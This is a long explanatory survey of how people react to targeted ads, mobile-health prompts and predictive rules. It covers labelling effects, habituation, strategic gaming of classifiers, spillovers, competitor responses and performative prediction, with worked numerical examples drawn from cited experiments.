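The Conversation article *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* compares targeting people with adverts to labelling them. In a classic study, people who had just given to charity were more likely to give again if someone called them charitable. An advert based on a person's own browsing may have a similar influence, because she takes it as a judgement about what she is like. The effect can extend beyond the advertised product. In another experiment, people who believed their browsing had triggered an advert for an environmentally friendly product became more interested in donating to an environmental charity.

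Targeting affects people only if the label it implies is plausible to them. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities, even when the researchers told them the adverts were targeted. Targeting may therefore strengthen a mild interest that a model has correctly detected, while a wrong guess has no effect. Someone reviewing the model later would see a purchase that matched its prediction but could not tell how much of the interest existed before the advert.

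The restaurant experiment measured what students said they would do, shortly after the researchers had told them why they were seeing the advert. Ordinary web users get much less explanation. The advertising industry marks targeted adverts with a small blue triangle, but surveys suggest that few people know what it means. The effect depends on people noticing the targeting, so it is probably weaker in everyday browsing than in the laboratory.

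Many targeted adverts imply something unflattering, for instance that the viewer needs to lose weight. In an experiment with 120 people, *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) found some support for the idea that such adverts temporarily change how people see themselves. Petro expected personalised adverts to do this by making people feel that others can see what they do online, but the results did not support that explanation. The effect did not detectably differ between people with high and low self-esteem.

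### Resistance to pressure and intrusion

Other people object when they realise they have been singled out. Psychologists call the urge to push back against pressure on one's choices "reactance". Ascarza and colleagues acknowledge that reactance or distrust may have contributed to the departures in their experiment, which did not measure customers' attitudes. They also cite a study by Costa and Kahn (2013) in which households learned how their energy use compared with that of others. Consumption fell by 2% on average, but it rose among conservatives while falling among liberals.

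Research described by UCLA Anderson Review found that when adverts were aimed at a single race or gender, people clicked on them less, were less inclined to buy and trusted the brand less. Showing only women or only people of one race could be enough to provoke this reaction. In one experiment, nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of a plaster advert on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 6.24 among those told that the advert targeted only Black consumers, and 6.99 among those told that it was for a general audience. The difference is modest, and both averages are above the middle of the scale. People were more receptive when an advert gave a reason for targeting their group.

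The best recent field evidence counts against the idea that people generally dislike targeted advertising. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension, which replaced targeted adverts with untargeted ones for some of them. Among these users, clicks on adverts fell sharply, and so did engagement with Facebook in the long run. If targeting put most people off, both should have risen. For other users, the extension hid 82% of all adverts, which increased the time they spent on Facebook by only 6%.

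The Facebook experiment measures a net effect, so some users may have resented targeting while a larger number found the adverts more relevant. It also concerns targeting that users may not notice, whereas a phone call about someone's bill or an advert that visibly singles out one race is much harder to miss. A company that finds no resistance to subtle targeting should be careful about assuming the same for conspicuous targeting. Reactions may also vary with age, as The Conversation reports that older consumers are more likely to find behavioural targeting intrusive, while most of the researchers' own students liked it.

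### Prompts that wear off

Habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening, requires repeated contact, whereas the reactions described so far can follow a single contact. Some of the clearest measurements of habituation come from HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to move more. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) counts four trials of the app since 2015.

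The first trial lasted six weeks and had 44 participants, 37 of whom the researchers included in their analyses. Five times a day, unless the person was unavailable, for example because they were driving, the app randomly decided whether to send a suggestion, with a 60% chance of sending one. Half the suggestions were for a walk of a few minutes. The rest, which the researchers called anti-sedentary suggestions, were for a minute or two of movement. In this design, called a micro-randomised trial, the app randomises each person repeatedly, so researchers can estimate the effect of a suggestion in the first week separately from its effect in the sixth.

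In a trial of 37 people, a walking suggestion initially added 167 steps over the next half hour. Averaged over the whole trial, it added about 35 to the 253 steps that people would otherwise take in that time. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the effect was no longer detectable by day 29. With so few people, a small effect could have persisted undetected, but the decline itself seems solid, since *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) found it with all five statistical methods it used.

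*Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (Yu and Qian, 2024) examines the step counts minute by minute. People began to respond about 10 minutes after a suggestion arrived, and the effect was gone after about 40. Anti-sedentary suggestions had a larger effect than walking suggestions at first, but their effect faded much faster. This rapid decline may explain why an earlier analysis found no detectable effect of anti-sedentary suggestions over the six weeks as a whole. Yu and Qian suspect that participants got used to these suggestions especially quickly, and propose varying their content more.

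A trial that sent daily texts to students gives more tentative support for the same conclusion. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* concludes that such messages may increase people's step counts, but that the benefit shrinks over time.

The second HeartSteps trial, which lasted a year, seems more encouraging, but the evidence is limited. In *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues (2025) modelled ten of the trial's participants individually. For each, every extra message in a day predicted 13 to 26 more page views in the app. But the researchers selected people with fairly complete data, and people who tire of an app tend to stop supplying data. Their model also assumes the relationship stays the same over time, so it cannot detect a decline. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement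 Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response can be a sign of disengagement, and an analyst who treats it as neutral will underestimate how many people have lost interest.

### Writing the response as a function of past exposure

The potential outcomes used so far, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it, have no place for earlier prompts. Let Tₜ be 1 if a person receives a prompt on day t and 0 otherwise, and let Hₜ = (T₁, …, Tₜ₋₁) be the record of prompts before that day. The average effect of a prompt on someone with a particular history h is then

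τ(h) = E[Yₜ(1, h) − Yₜ(0, h)].

A trial gives direct evidence about τ(h) only for the histories that occur in it. A company planning to send daily prompts for a year needs to know τ for people who have already received hundreds, but nobody in a one-week trial of daily prompts has received more than seven.

Even for a single year, the number of possible histories is enormous, so analysts assume that a history matters only through a summary called a state. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) gives each type of message a state x, which changes from day to day according to a rule, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, Tₜ). The expected response is g(θ, xₜ), where θ is a fixed number that describes how well the message works. Sending the message can lower the state, and a break can restore it. The paper tests a method for choosing messages on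 data from two micro-randomised trials, one about physical activity and one about bipolar disorder. The method came closer to the best possible choices than existing methods did. Its main weakness is that the analyst has to know the rule f in advance.

Suppose a walking app sends one prompt a day. A prompt adds 200 · s steps, where s is the person's sensitivity. Everyone starts with s = 1, and each prompt reduces s by 5%. In the simplest case, s never recovers, so the nth prompt adds 200 · 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ steps. In a second case, s recovers each night by 1% of the gap between its current value and 1.

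| | Steps gained in first week | Yearly gain projected from first week | Actual yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1,207 | 62,900 | 4,000 |
| Slow recovery | 1,212 | 63,200 | 15,100 |

A one-week trial would overstate the yearly gain by a factor of almost 16 in the first case and about four in the second. Over a year, one programme produces nearly four times the gain of the other, but their first weeks differ by only five steps, so the company could not tell them apart from the trial. Testing more people for a week would not help much. The company would have to run a longer trial, or give some people a break from the prompts and see whether their response recovers.

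The 5% is invented, but the HeartSteps results are compatible with a similar rate. Participants received about 100 suggestions each. If an initial gain of 167 steps shrinks by 5% with every suggestion, the average gain over 100 suggestions is 33 steps, close to the trial's result of 35.

If people recover slowly, the app could also send fewer prompts. A prompt every third day would add about 10,900 steps over the year, which is 72% of the gain from daily prompts, with a third of the interruptions. Whether that is the better policy depends on how much each interruption annoys people and how fast they recover. People recovered slowly in the text-message campaigns that Ebbes and colleagues analysed.

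### Learning whether a message is worth attention

People can habituate to messages whatever they contain, but they also learn from the content. Someone who clicks on a few search adverts and finds them useless may stop looking at adverts, while someone who finds them helpful may look more often. Researchers at Google call these changes "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness".

It is hard to measure how users learn to react to adverts with an ordinary experiment. Suppose Google shows one group of users the current page and another group a page with more adverts. After three months, any difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the new page with the effect of what users have learned from seeing it. The immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the site, and even small variations can hide the effect of learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment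 design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistical models, so they changed the experiment.

Their simpler design ends with a period in which both groups see page A, so any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the groups saw before. But the researchers learn nothing until the test is over, which can take months. Their second design gives results during the test by adding a third group, which the company draws afresh every day from a large pool of users who normally see A.

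| Group | Page today | Usual page until now |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A |
| Fresh each day | B | A |
| Long-term | B | B |

Write Y(B; A) for the average number of clicks by people who see B today after a history of A, and so on. Then

Y(B; B) − Y(A; A) = [Y(B; A) − Y(A; A)] + [Y(B; B) − Y(B; A)].

The first bracket is the immediate effect and the second is the learned effect. Both groups in the second bracket see the same page on the same day, so a holiday or a change elsewhere on the site affects both in the same way.

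The researchers used this design to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then settled. The learned effect after d days roughly followed the curve

L(d) = L∞ · (1 − e^(−λd)),

where L∞ is the final effect and λ is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten changes. If a new change has the same λ, a team can estimate its final effect before the curve has levelled off.

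The quality of the adverts people had seen predicted which way their behaviour would change. The researchers had few data points, because each required a study of about three months, and the effects of changing the page's visual design were much harder to predict. Google identified users by their cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, so people who rarely delete cookies might have distorted the results. The researchers think this unlikely, partly because a distortion from cookies would not explain why advert quality predicts the changes in behaviour. They also report that larger changes to the page produced larger learned effects, as one would expect if the effects were real.

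Learning does not always matter this much. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used a similar design to vary how many adverts LinkedIn members saw in their feed. Over the first three months, the long-term effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Facebook users also barely changed how long they spent on the site when most of the adverts were removed. Google's result is compatible with this, because people can learn to ignore adverts without spending less time on a site.

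### When the reaction helps

Google's advertisers and users both stood to gain if people learned that adverts were worth reading, so the company changed its policies to encourage this. In 2011, it altered the formula that ranks search adverts to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and for the business, although a short test might have favoured showing more adverts. This is the company's own account, but it describes an expensive decision that went against the short-term figures.

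The fading effect in HeartSteps could be partly good news. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) examined how suggestions during the trial affected participants' step counts in the sixth week. Early suggestions seemed to help more than later ones. By the later suggestions, some participants may have formed a habit of walking and no longer needed reminders, or they may have grown tired of the messages and stopped paying attention.

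The effect of a prompt is Yₜ(1, h) − Yₜ(0, h), and it shrinks if people walk less when prompted or more when not prompted. Suppose someone takes 250 steps without a prompt and 420 with one, a gain of 170. Six weeks later, the gain has fallen to 20. If she takes 400 steps without a prompt and 420 with one, the programme has succeeded. If she takes 250 and 270, she has largely stopped responding. The estimated effect is the same in both cases, so a targeting rule based on it would treat them alike. The number of steps without a prompt distinguishes them, but better weather could raise that number too. To rule this out, researchers need a holdout group who never receive prompts.

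Nudges do not always form habits. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), a small three-week study, participants spent an average of 41 hours and 27 minutes on their phones in the first week. In the second week, notifications told them how much they were using their apps, and the average fell by 6%. In the third week, after the notifications had stopped, it rose to an hour more than in the first week. Some of these changes may be ordinary weekly variation, but participants showed no sign of continuing to use their phones less once the notifications ended.

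## How a population adapts through gaming, spillovers and competition

A company can discover most of the reactions described so far by contacting a random sample of its customers and watching them for long enough. Other reactions appear only when people know the targeting rule, or when many people receive the intervention at once. In the invented coupon trial, nobody abandoned a basket to get a discount, because nobody yet knew that this would earn one. Once a rule is public or widely used, people can change the characteristics it depends on, one person's treatment can affect another person, and competitors can respond.

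### Changing one's features to pass a test

Children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used the number of books at home to choose its pupils, parents could simply buy books and leave them unread. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, used this example to introduce a model of gaming. An institution publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people according to their features x. A person who knows the rule can change her features to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and she chooses x′ to maximise

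f(x′) − c(x, x′).

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the institution's rule f equals 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. Someone the rule would reject changes her features only if she can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The institution chooses f knowing people will respond this way, and it wants to classify them correctly according to their original features.

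Suppose a lender gives applicants scores from 0 to 99, and ten people apply at every score. Only those at 60 or above will repay. A loan is worth 100 to each applicant. She can raise her score at a cost of 10 per point, but this makes her no more likely to repay. She will raise it by at most nine points, because ten would cost as much as the loan is worth. If the lender sets the cut-off at 60, everyone from 51 to 59 will move up to 60, and the lender will accept 90 people who default. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) derives the same pattern for a more general cost function, where people in a band just below the cut-off move up to it and everyone else stays put.

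A lender who foresees this can set the cut-off at 69. Only applicants who start at 60 or above can afford to reach it, so the lender accepts all 400 people who will repay and nobody else. However, 90 of the 400 must now spend an average of 50 each to raise scores that were already good enough. Researchers call the average cost to deserving applicants the "social burden" of a rule. Here it is 4,500 divided by 400, or 11.25.

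Finding the best rule is harder when people have many features to change. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs of the form max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}, which covers the book example, where moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were wrong. However, they had to model how the spammers would react.

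Plenty of evidence shows that people game real rules. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for welfare eligibility, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Some responses to a rule are not gaming, however. A pupil who studies because a school selects by examination may really learn more, in which case the score remains informative.

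### An experiment with gaming in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that estimate their creditworthiness from how they use their phones. Lenders usually keep the formula secret, but people can still discover it. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) recount a press report about a fraudster who spent several months working out a lender's approval rules with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. They wanted to know whether a lender could instead publish its formula and account for gaming in advance.

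The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their phone use for about 16 weeks. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. In some of the early weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did. In others, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for instance with 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Some behaviours changed much more easily than others in response to these rewards. An extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

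The researchers used these responses to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. They assumed that moving a behaviour from x to x′ costs a person ½c(x′ − x)². If a rule pays β per unit, she gains β(x′ − x) minus that cost, so she does best by increasing the behaviour by β/c units. The estimated c was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so a cent per unit should produce roughly 29 extra texts or two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to game the rule as someone at the 10th.

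These differences between people do most of the damage to accuracy. If everyone sent 20 extra texts, an analyst could subtract 20 from each count. But if some send 10 extra and others 40, a high count may come from the sort of person the lender wants or from someone who is good at gaming. An ordinary linear model chooses α and β to minimise the average of (y − α − βx)², where y is the characteristic to be predicted. The researchers' "strategy-robust" method minimises the average of

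(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

with c varying from person to person. It therefore judges each candidate rule by the behaviour that the rule would provoke. This usually reduces the weight on behaviours that some people can change much more easily than others. If the people the lender wants are the ones who can change a behaviour most easily, the method can increase its weight.

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they had a high income. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used an ordinary rule or a robust one, and whether participants could see the formula. The robust rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters and dropped incoming texts.

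| Typical error in payments for the income challenge | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| On behaviour without incentives | $3.57 | $3.58 |
| Predicted if people see the formula | $3.67 | $3.59 |
| Actual, formula hidden | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Actual, formula visible | $3.68 | $3.48 |

When participants could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 5% lower than the ordinary rule's. Across all the predicted characteristics, the robust rule's error was 12% lower. Showing people the formula made the ordinary rules 17% worse on average and the robust rules 6% worse.

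These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The comparison for income with a visible formula uses only 164 weekly observations. The robust rule also did better when people could game it than when they behaved as usual, which may well be chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with, so neither rule had much accuracy to lose. A lender with a better model would have more to lose from gaming, and the experiment can't show how much of that loss the method would prevent.

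Lenders often deal with gaming by retraining an ordinary model whenever its accuracy falls. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this using their estimates of how hard it is for people to change their behaviour. After about four rounds, the retrained model did nearly as well as the one designed to withstand gaming, but further retraining made it worse.

### People who game imperfectly

The basic model assumes that everyone knows the rule and their own costs, and calculates the best response exactly. If so, the population would have a gap just below any cut-off and a cluster exactly on it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that real data often look different. Many US lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cut-off, but the scores in a 2003 dataset show no jump there. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant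 jump where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants have a motive to post fake reviews. In Kenya, participants who could see the formula tended to move in the right direction but by very different amounts, while those who could not often moved in the wrong direction.

Marks in New York's high school exit exams clustered just above the pass marks because the teachers who graded the papers raised some marks that fell just short. The clusters disappeared after the authorities reformed grading. Perfect gaming seems to require both exact knowledge of the rule and close control over the score, which teachers had and pupils did not. The evidence from credit scores is less clear because lenders also consider other information and use different cut-offs.

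Even a few people who don't game can change what happens when an institution retrains. Suppose the invented lender learns after each round which applicants would have repaid, including those it rejected, and then picks the cut-off that would have made the fewest errors on that round's scores. If everyone games, the cut-off climbs from 60 to 64, one point at a time, and stays there. If one applicant in ten at each score never games, the cut-off still climbs to 64, but then falls back to 60 and starts climbing again. It falls because, at a cut-off of 64, the gamers with true scores from 60 to 63 have moved up, leaving only applicants at those scores who don't game and would repay. The lender lowers the cut-off to 60 to accept them, and the gamers then adjust to it. The lender makes between 49 and 81 errors per round in this cycle, but would make only nine if it kept the cut-off at 69.

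Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that this happens more generally. In their one-dimensional model, retraining changes every cut-off if some people game perfectly and others, chosen at random, don't game at all. They also showed that, among a broad class of models of how people behave, the one that assumes perfect gaming leads an institution to choose the strictest cut-off and so impose the largest social burden. If half of the invented lender's applicants never game, a cut-off of 69 wrongly rejects 45 people and a cut-off of 60 wrongly accepts 45. Choosing 69 therefore doesn't improve accuracy, but it burdens deserving applicants who have to raise their scores to reach it.

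As an alternative, they propose a "noisy response" model, in which each person responds as if the numbers that define the rule, such as a cut-off, were θ + ξ. Here θ is the true value and ξ is a random error that averages zero, so some people stop short of the real cut-off and others go further than they need to. The scores of the population as a whole then change smoothly as the cut-off moves. This guarantees that there is a rule that small adjustments in retraining would leave unchanged, even when some people don't game. In simulations, the best cut-off was lower when people's errors were larger. An institution could use information about individuals to estimate the costs and the size of these errors without first deploying a rule. The model fits the evidence better than perfect gaming does, though the researchers tested its consequences only in simulations.

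### Clicks that users mean the algorithm to see

Loan applicants want a favourable decision whether or not it is correct. People who use a music or video service usually want the system to understand their tastes, but they may still change their behaviour to influence it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so song selection by the algorithm could not explain differences between groups.

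Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give particular weight to their likes and dislikes. These people liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those told that it would give weight to how long they listened. The researchers also told a random half of all participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to provide the algorithm with more information.

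Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time gave fewer likes than people told nothing about the algorithm, although neither group's instructions mentioned likes. People promised recommendations also clicked more on other controls that nobody had mentioned. These results make it less likely that a wish to please the researchers fully explains the behaviour. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they tried to influence recommendations in everyday life. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored songs they liked for fear of getting too many similar ones.

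A platform that treats every like as a sign of taste may therefore misread its data, and a change in the algorithm may change how often people click "like" even if their tastes stay the same. The experiment did not measure how this affects recommendations. Some of this behaviour may improve them, since users are trying to tell the system what they want.

### When one person's treatment affects another

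A small trial can mislead about a full rollout even when nobody is trying to influence the rule. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 30 vacancies, and employers are twice as likely to hire someone who has received counselling. If the town counsels 50 people at random, 20 of them find work, compared with 10 of the other 50. The trial shows an effect of 20 percentage points. But if the town counsels all 100, 30 of them find work, the same number as if it had counselled nobody.

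This is interference, where one person's treatment changes another's outcome. We can write the average outcome as Y(d, g), where d is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for those who do not, and g is the share of other people who receive it. The trial measures Y(1, ½) − Y(0, ½), which is 40% − 20%. To decide on a full rollout, the town needs Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which is 30% − 30%. Adding more people to the trial won't help measure this second difference, because everyone in the town faces the same g. An uplift model built on this trial's data would also count a job taken from a neighbour as a gain.

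The usual remedy is to randomise by cluster. Researchers divide people into groups that hardly affect one another, such as towns or schools, and treat everyone in randomly chosen groups. They then compare treated and untreated groups to estimate the effect of a full rollout. To measure how much of the effect comes at other people's expense, they can also vary the share of people they treat within each group.

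Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, did this in France with a job-placement programme for graduates under 30 who had been out of work for a long time. Private agencies provided the counselling, with about 30 clients per caseworker instead of the usual 120. The researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers to be assigned to the programme in each of 235 local areas at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and then randomly chose which individuals to assign. Job seekers in the 0% areas served as a comparison group in which nobody received the extra help.

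Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) presented preliminary results in slides before the article appeared. The slides give the programme's effect, in percentage points, on the share of unemployed people who had a durable fixed-term contract after six months.

| Comparison | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to counselling, against others in the same areas | +2.8 | +5.1 | +1.6 |
| Not assigned, against areas without the programme | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.8 |
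| Assigned to counselling, against areas without the programme | +1.9 | +1.2 | +2.4 |

An ordinary trial would have found only the result in the first row. For men, about three-quarters of the apparent gain arose because those who missed out did worse than they would have without the programme. The harm to these men was 5.5 points in weak labour markets and 1.7 elsewhere. J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports that in extremely competitive markets, employment among people without counselling was 7.7 points lower than in areas with no programme. The published article adds that the gains were temporary and concludes that the programme had very little net benefit.

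The evidence for displacement is strongest in these subgroups. For men and women together, the estimated loss of 0.9 points has a standard error of 1.1, so it could be due to chance. The researchers were surprised to find no sign of displacement among women. Some of the harm may also have fallen on people outside the study, such as less educated job seekers competing for the same jobs.

Cluster trials have to be large because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. If each cluster contains m people whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated effect rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 people per cluster and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about three, so a trial of 10,000 people is about as precise as an individually randomised trial of 3,400. Smaller clusters would improve precision, but more of the effect would spill over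 from one cluster to another.

### Friends who keep each other as customers

Spillovers can also add to the benefit of an intervention. *Target the ego or target the group*, by Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, reports an experiment with a company that sells television, internet and telephone packages to over a million households. The researchers used a predictive model to find customers likely to leave, and counted households as friends if they had called each other repeatedly on evenings and weekends. Each month for eight months, they randomly chose which likely leavers the company would try to call with a retention offer and, separately, whether it would also try to call their friends.

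Without any proactive calls, 17.2% of the likely leavers left. Listing them for a call reduced this by 1.9 percentage points, and listing their friends as well reduced it by another 1.3 points. The likely leavers' value to the company rose by 2.1% when the company contacted only them, and by 6.4% when it also contacted their friends. The friends themselves were no more or less likely to leave. The researchers think likely leavers learned something reassuring from their friends, perhaps that other people were staying or had received similar offers, but the experiment did not record what they said to each other.

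A company that tested only calls to individual customers would have missed this extra benefit. It might also have underestimated the effect of its calls if the control group included friends of the customers it called. Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which a prepaid phone company gave credit to a random two-thirds of 961 customers who were about to lose their service. The credit raised those customers' phone use by 35% and their contacts' use by 10%, and the contacts also became less likely to leave. Calls between customers of the same network were free, so each customer who stayed made the service more useful to the others. The television and internet experiment had no such link between customers, which makes its result more surprising.

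### Rivals who copy or counter a campaign

Competing firms affect one another through the market. If one firm finds a cheaper way to win customers, its rivals lose sales and may copy it. A simple economic model shows how much of the first firm's gain can then disappear. In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and four firms each have a cost of 20 per unit. A campaign effectively reduces a firm's cost by 5. If each firm chooses its best output given what the others produce, firm i produces

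qᵢ = (100 − 4cᵢ + the sum of its rivals' costs) / 5,

where cᵢ is its own cost, and its profit is qᵢ².

| Firms with the advantage | Profit of a firm with it | Profit of a firm without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 256 |
| 1 | 400 | 225 |
| 2 | 361 | 196 |
| 3 | 324 | 169 |
| 4 | 289 | – |

The first firm gains 144 as long as no rival copies it, but its gain falls to 33 once all of them have. A researcher who compares two firms that have the advantage with two that don't will find a difference of 165, five times what each firm gains when all of them have it. If a campaign only moved customers from one firm to another, every firm would pay for the campaign and gain nothing once all of them ran one.

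Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, simulated markets of this kind to test whether standard statistical methods can detect the problem. The firms learned how much to produce by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. After 2,500 rounds, some began to receive a subsidy of 5 per unit. In four-firm markets where two randomly chosen firms received the subsidy, they earned about 152 more than the other two. Subsidising all four would have raised the average firm's profit by only 46. With eight firms, the difference was 99, and subsidising everyone would have raised average profit by 19.

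Demiroglu tried five methods, from a simple comparison of averages to causal forests. When every market had the same share of subsidised firms, chosen at random, all five recovered the difference between subsidised and unsubsidised firms but not the effect of subsidising everyone. When the share varied from a quarter to three-quarters across markets, methods that accounted for the share of subsidised rivals came within 10% of that effect. They did less well when a firm's costs and past profits influenced who received the subsidy, underestimating the effect by about a quarter in markets of eight firms. As in the French experiment, varying the share of treated units between markets was essential, and it mattered much more than the choice between the two machine learning methods.

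The simulation tests a subsidy in one artificial market, so its results are weak evidence about marketing campaigns. Its firms earned 1.2 to 1.8 times the profit that the standard theory predicts. In markets of 12 or more firms, they often hadn't settled on stable outputs, so the main results don't extend to markets of that size. The simulated firms adjusted their output to the market but could not plan a response to a particular rival. A real competitor might find out which customers a campaign targets and make them a better offer.

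Although a company cannot randomly assign its competitors' campaigns, it could run its own at different intensities in separate regions for long enough to let competitors react. This would show how the campaign performs after local competitors have responded. But if a competitor responds with a nationwide price cut, the regions without the campaign will be affected too, and the comparison between regions will not measure that part of the response.

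## Performative prediction, the theory of models that change their own data

Gaming, spillovers and competition can each turn a correct prediction into a wrong one once somebody acts on it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, because people would act on a forecast published by someone with enough authority, and their actions would change the outcome. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history of the subject with his argument.

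### Forecasts that come true after people read them

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a forecaster can in principle allow for people's reactions to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, while Simon wrote about elections, where a published forecast may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1. The outcome depends on the forecast, so y = R(ŷ) for some function R. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

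For a single number, the proof uses the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ. At ŷ = 0 the gap is R(0), which can't be negative, and at ŷ = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which can't be positive. If R is continuous, the gap must therefore equal zero at some ŷ from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts made up of several numbers.

Suppose a traffic service forecasts how congested a road will be, from 0 for empty to 1 for jammed, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is bad, so that a forecast of ŷ produces congestion of R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ. A forecast of 0.5 comes true. But a service that publishes yesterday's congestion as today's forecast never reaches 0.5 unless it starts there. If it starts by forecasting an empty road, everyone takes that road and it jams. The next day it forecasts a jam and the road is empty, and the forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1. If it starts at 0.4, they alternate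 between 0.4 and 0.6.

The theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists but gives no method for reaching it. In this example, the service could reach it with a small change, by forecasting the average outcome of all past days. It would publish 0, then 1, and then 0.5 from the third day on.

If outcomes do not change continuously with the forecast, there may be no forecast that comes true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example in which an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster can be right on average by choosing at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure. Perdomo also proved that, no matter how outcomes respond to forecasts, existing algorithms can efficiently produce randomised forecasts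 that match outcomes on average, even within many different groups of people. The proof assumes that forecasts affect people's outcomes but not their recorded characteristics.

### The distribution map

A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and its predictions are rarely perfect even if nobody reacts to them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory for this case. It describes a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. For every θ, the distribution map D gives the data D(θ) that would result from deploying that model, which in Pearl's terms is an intervention that sets the model to θ.

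The map doesn't specify why the data change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital model whose high-risk predictions prompt preventive care, which changes the relation between patients' features and their outcomes. A lender's model might instead change who applies. Strategic classification is a special case in which people alter their features to get a better decision. But the data can also change without anyone trying to manipulate the model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that drivers can make a route recommendation wrong just by following it.

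Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a single record z, and write

L(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(φ),

for the expected loss of model θ on data that model φ has produced. A test on held-back records estimates L(θ, φ), where φ is whatever model was in use when the institution collected them. Once the institution deploys θ, its expected loss is L(θ, θ).

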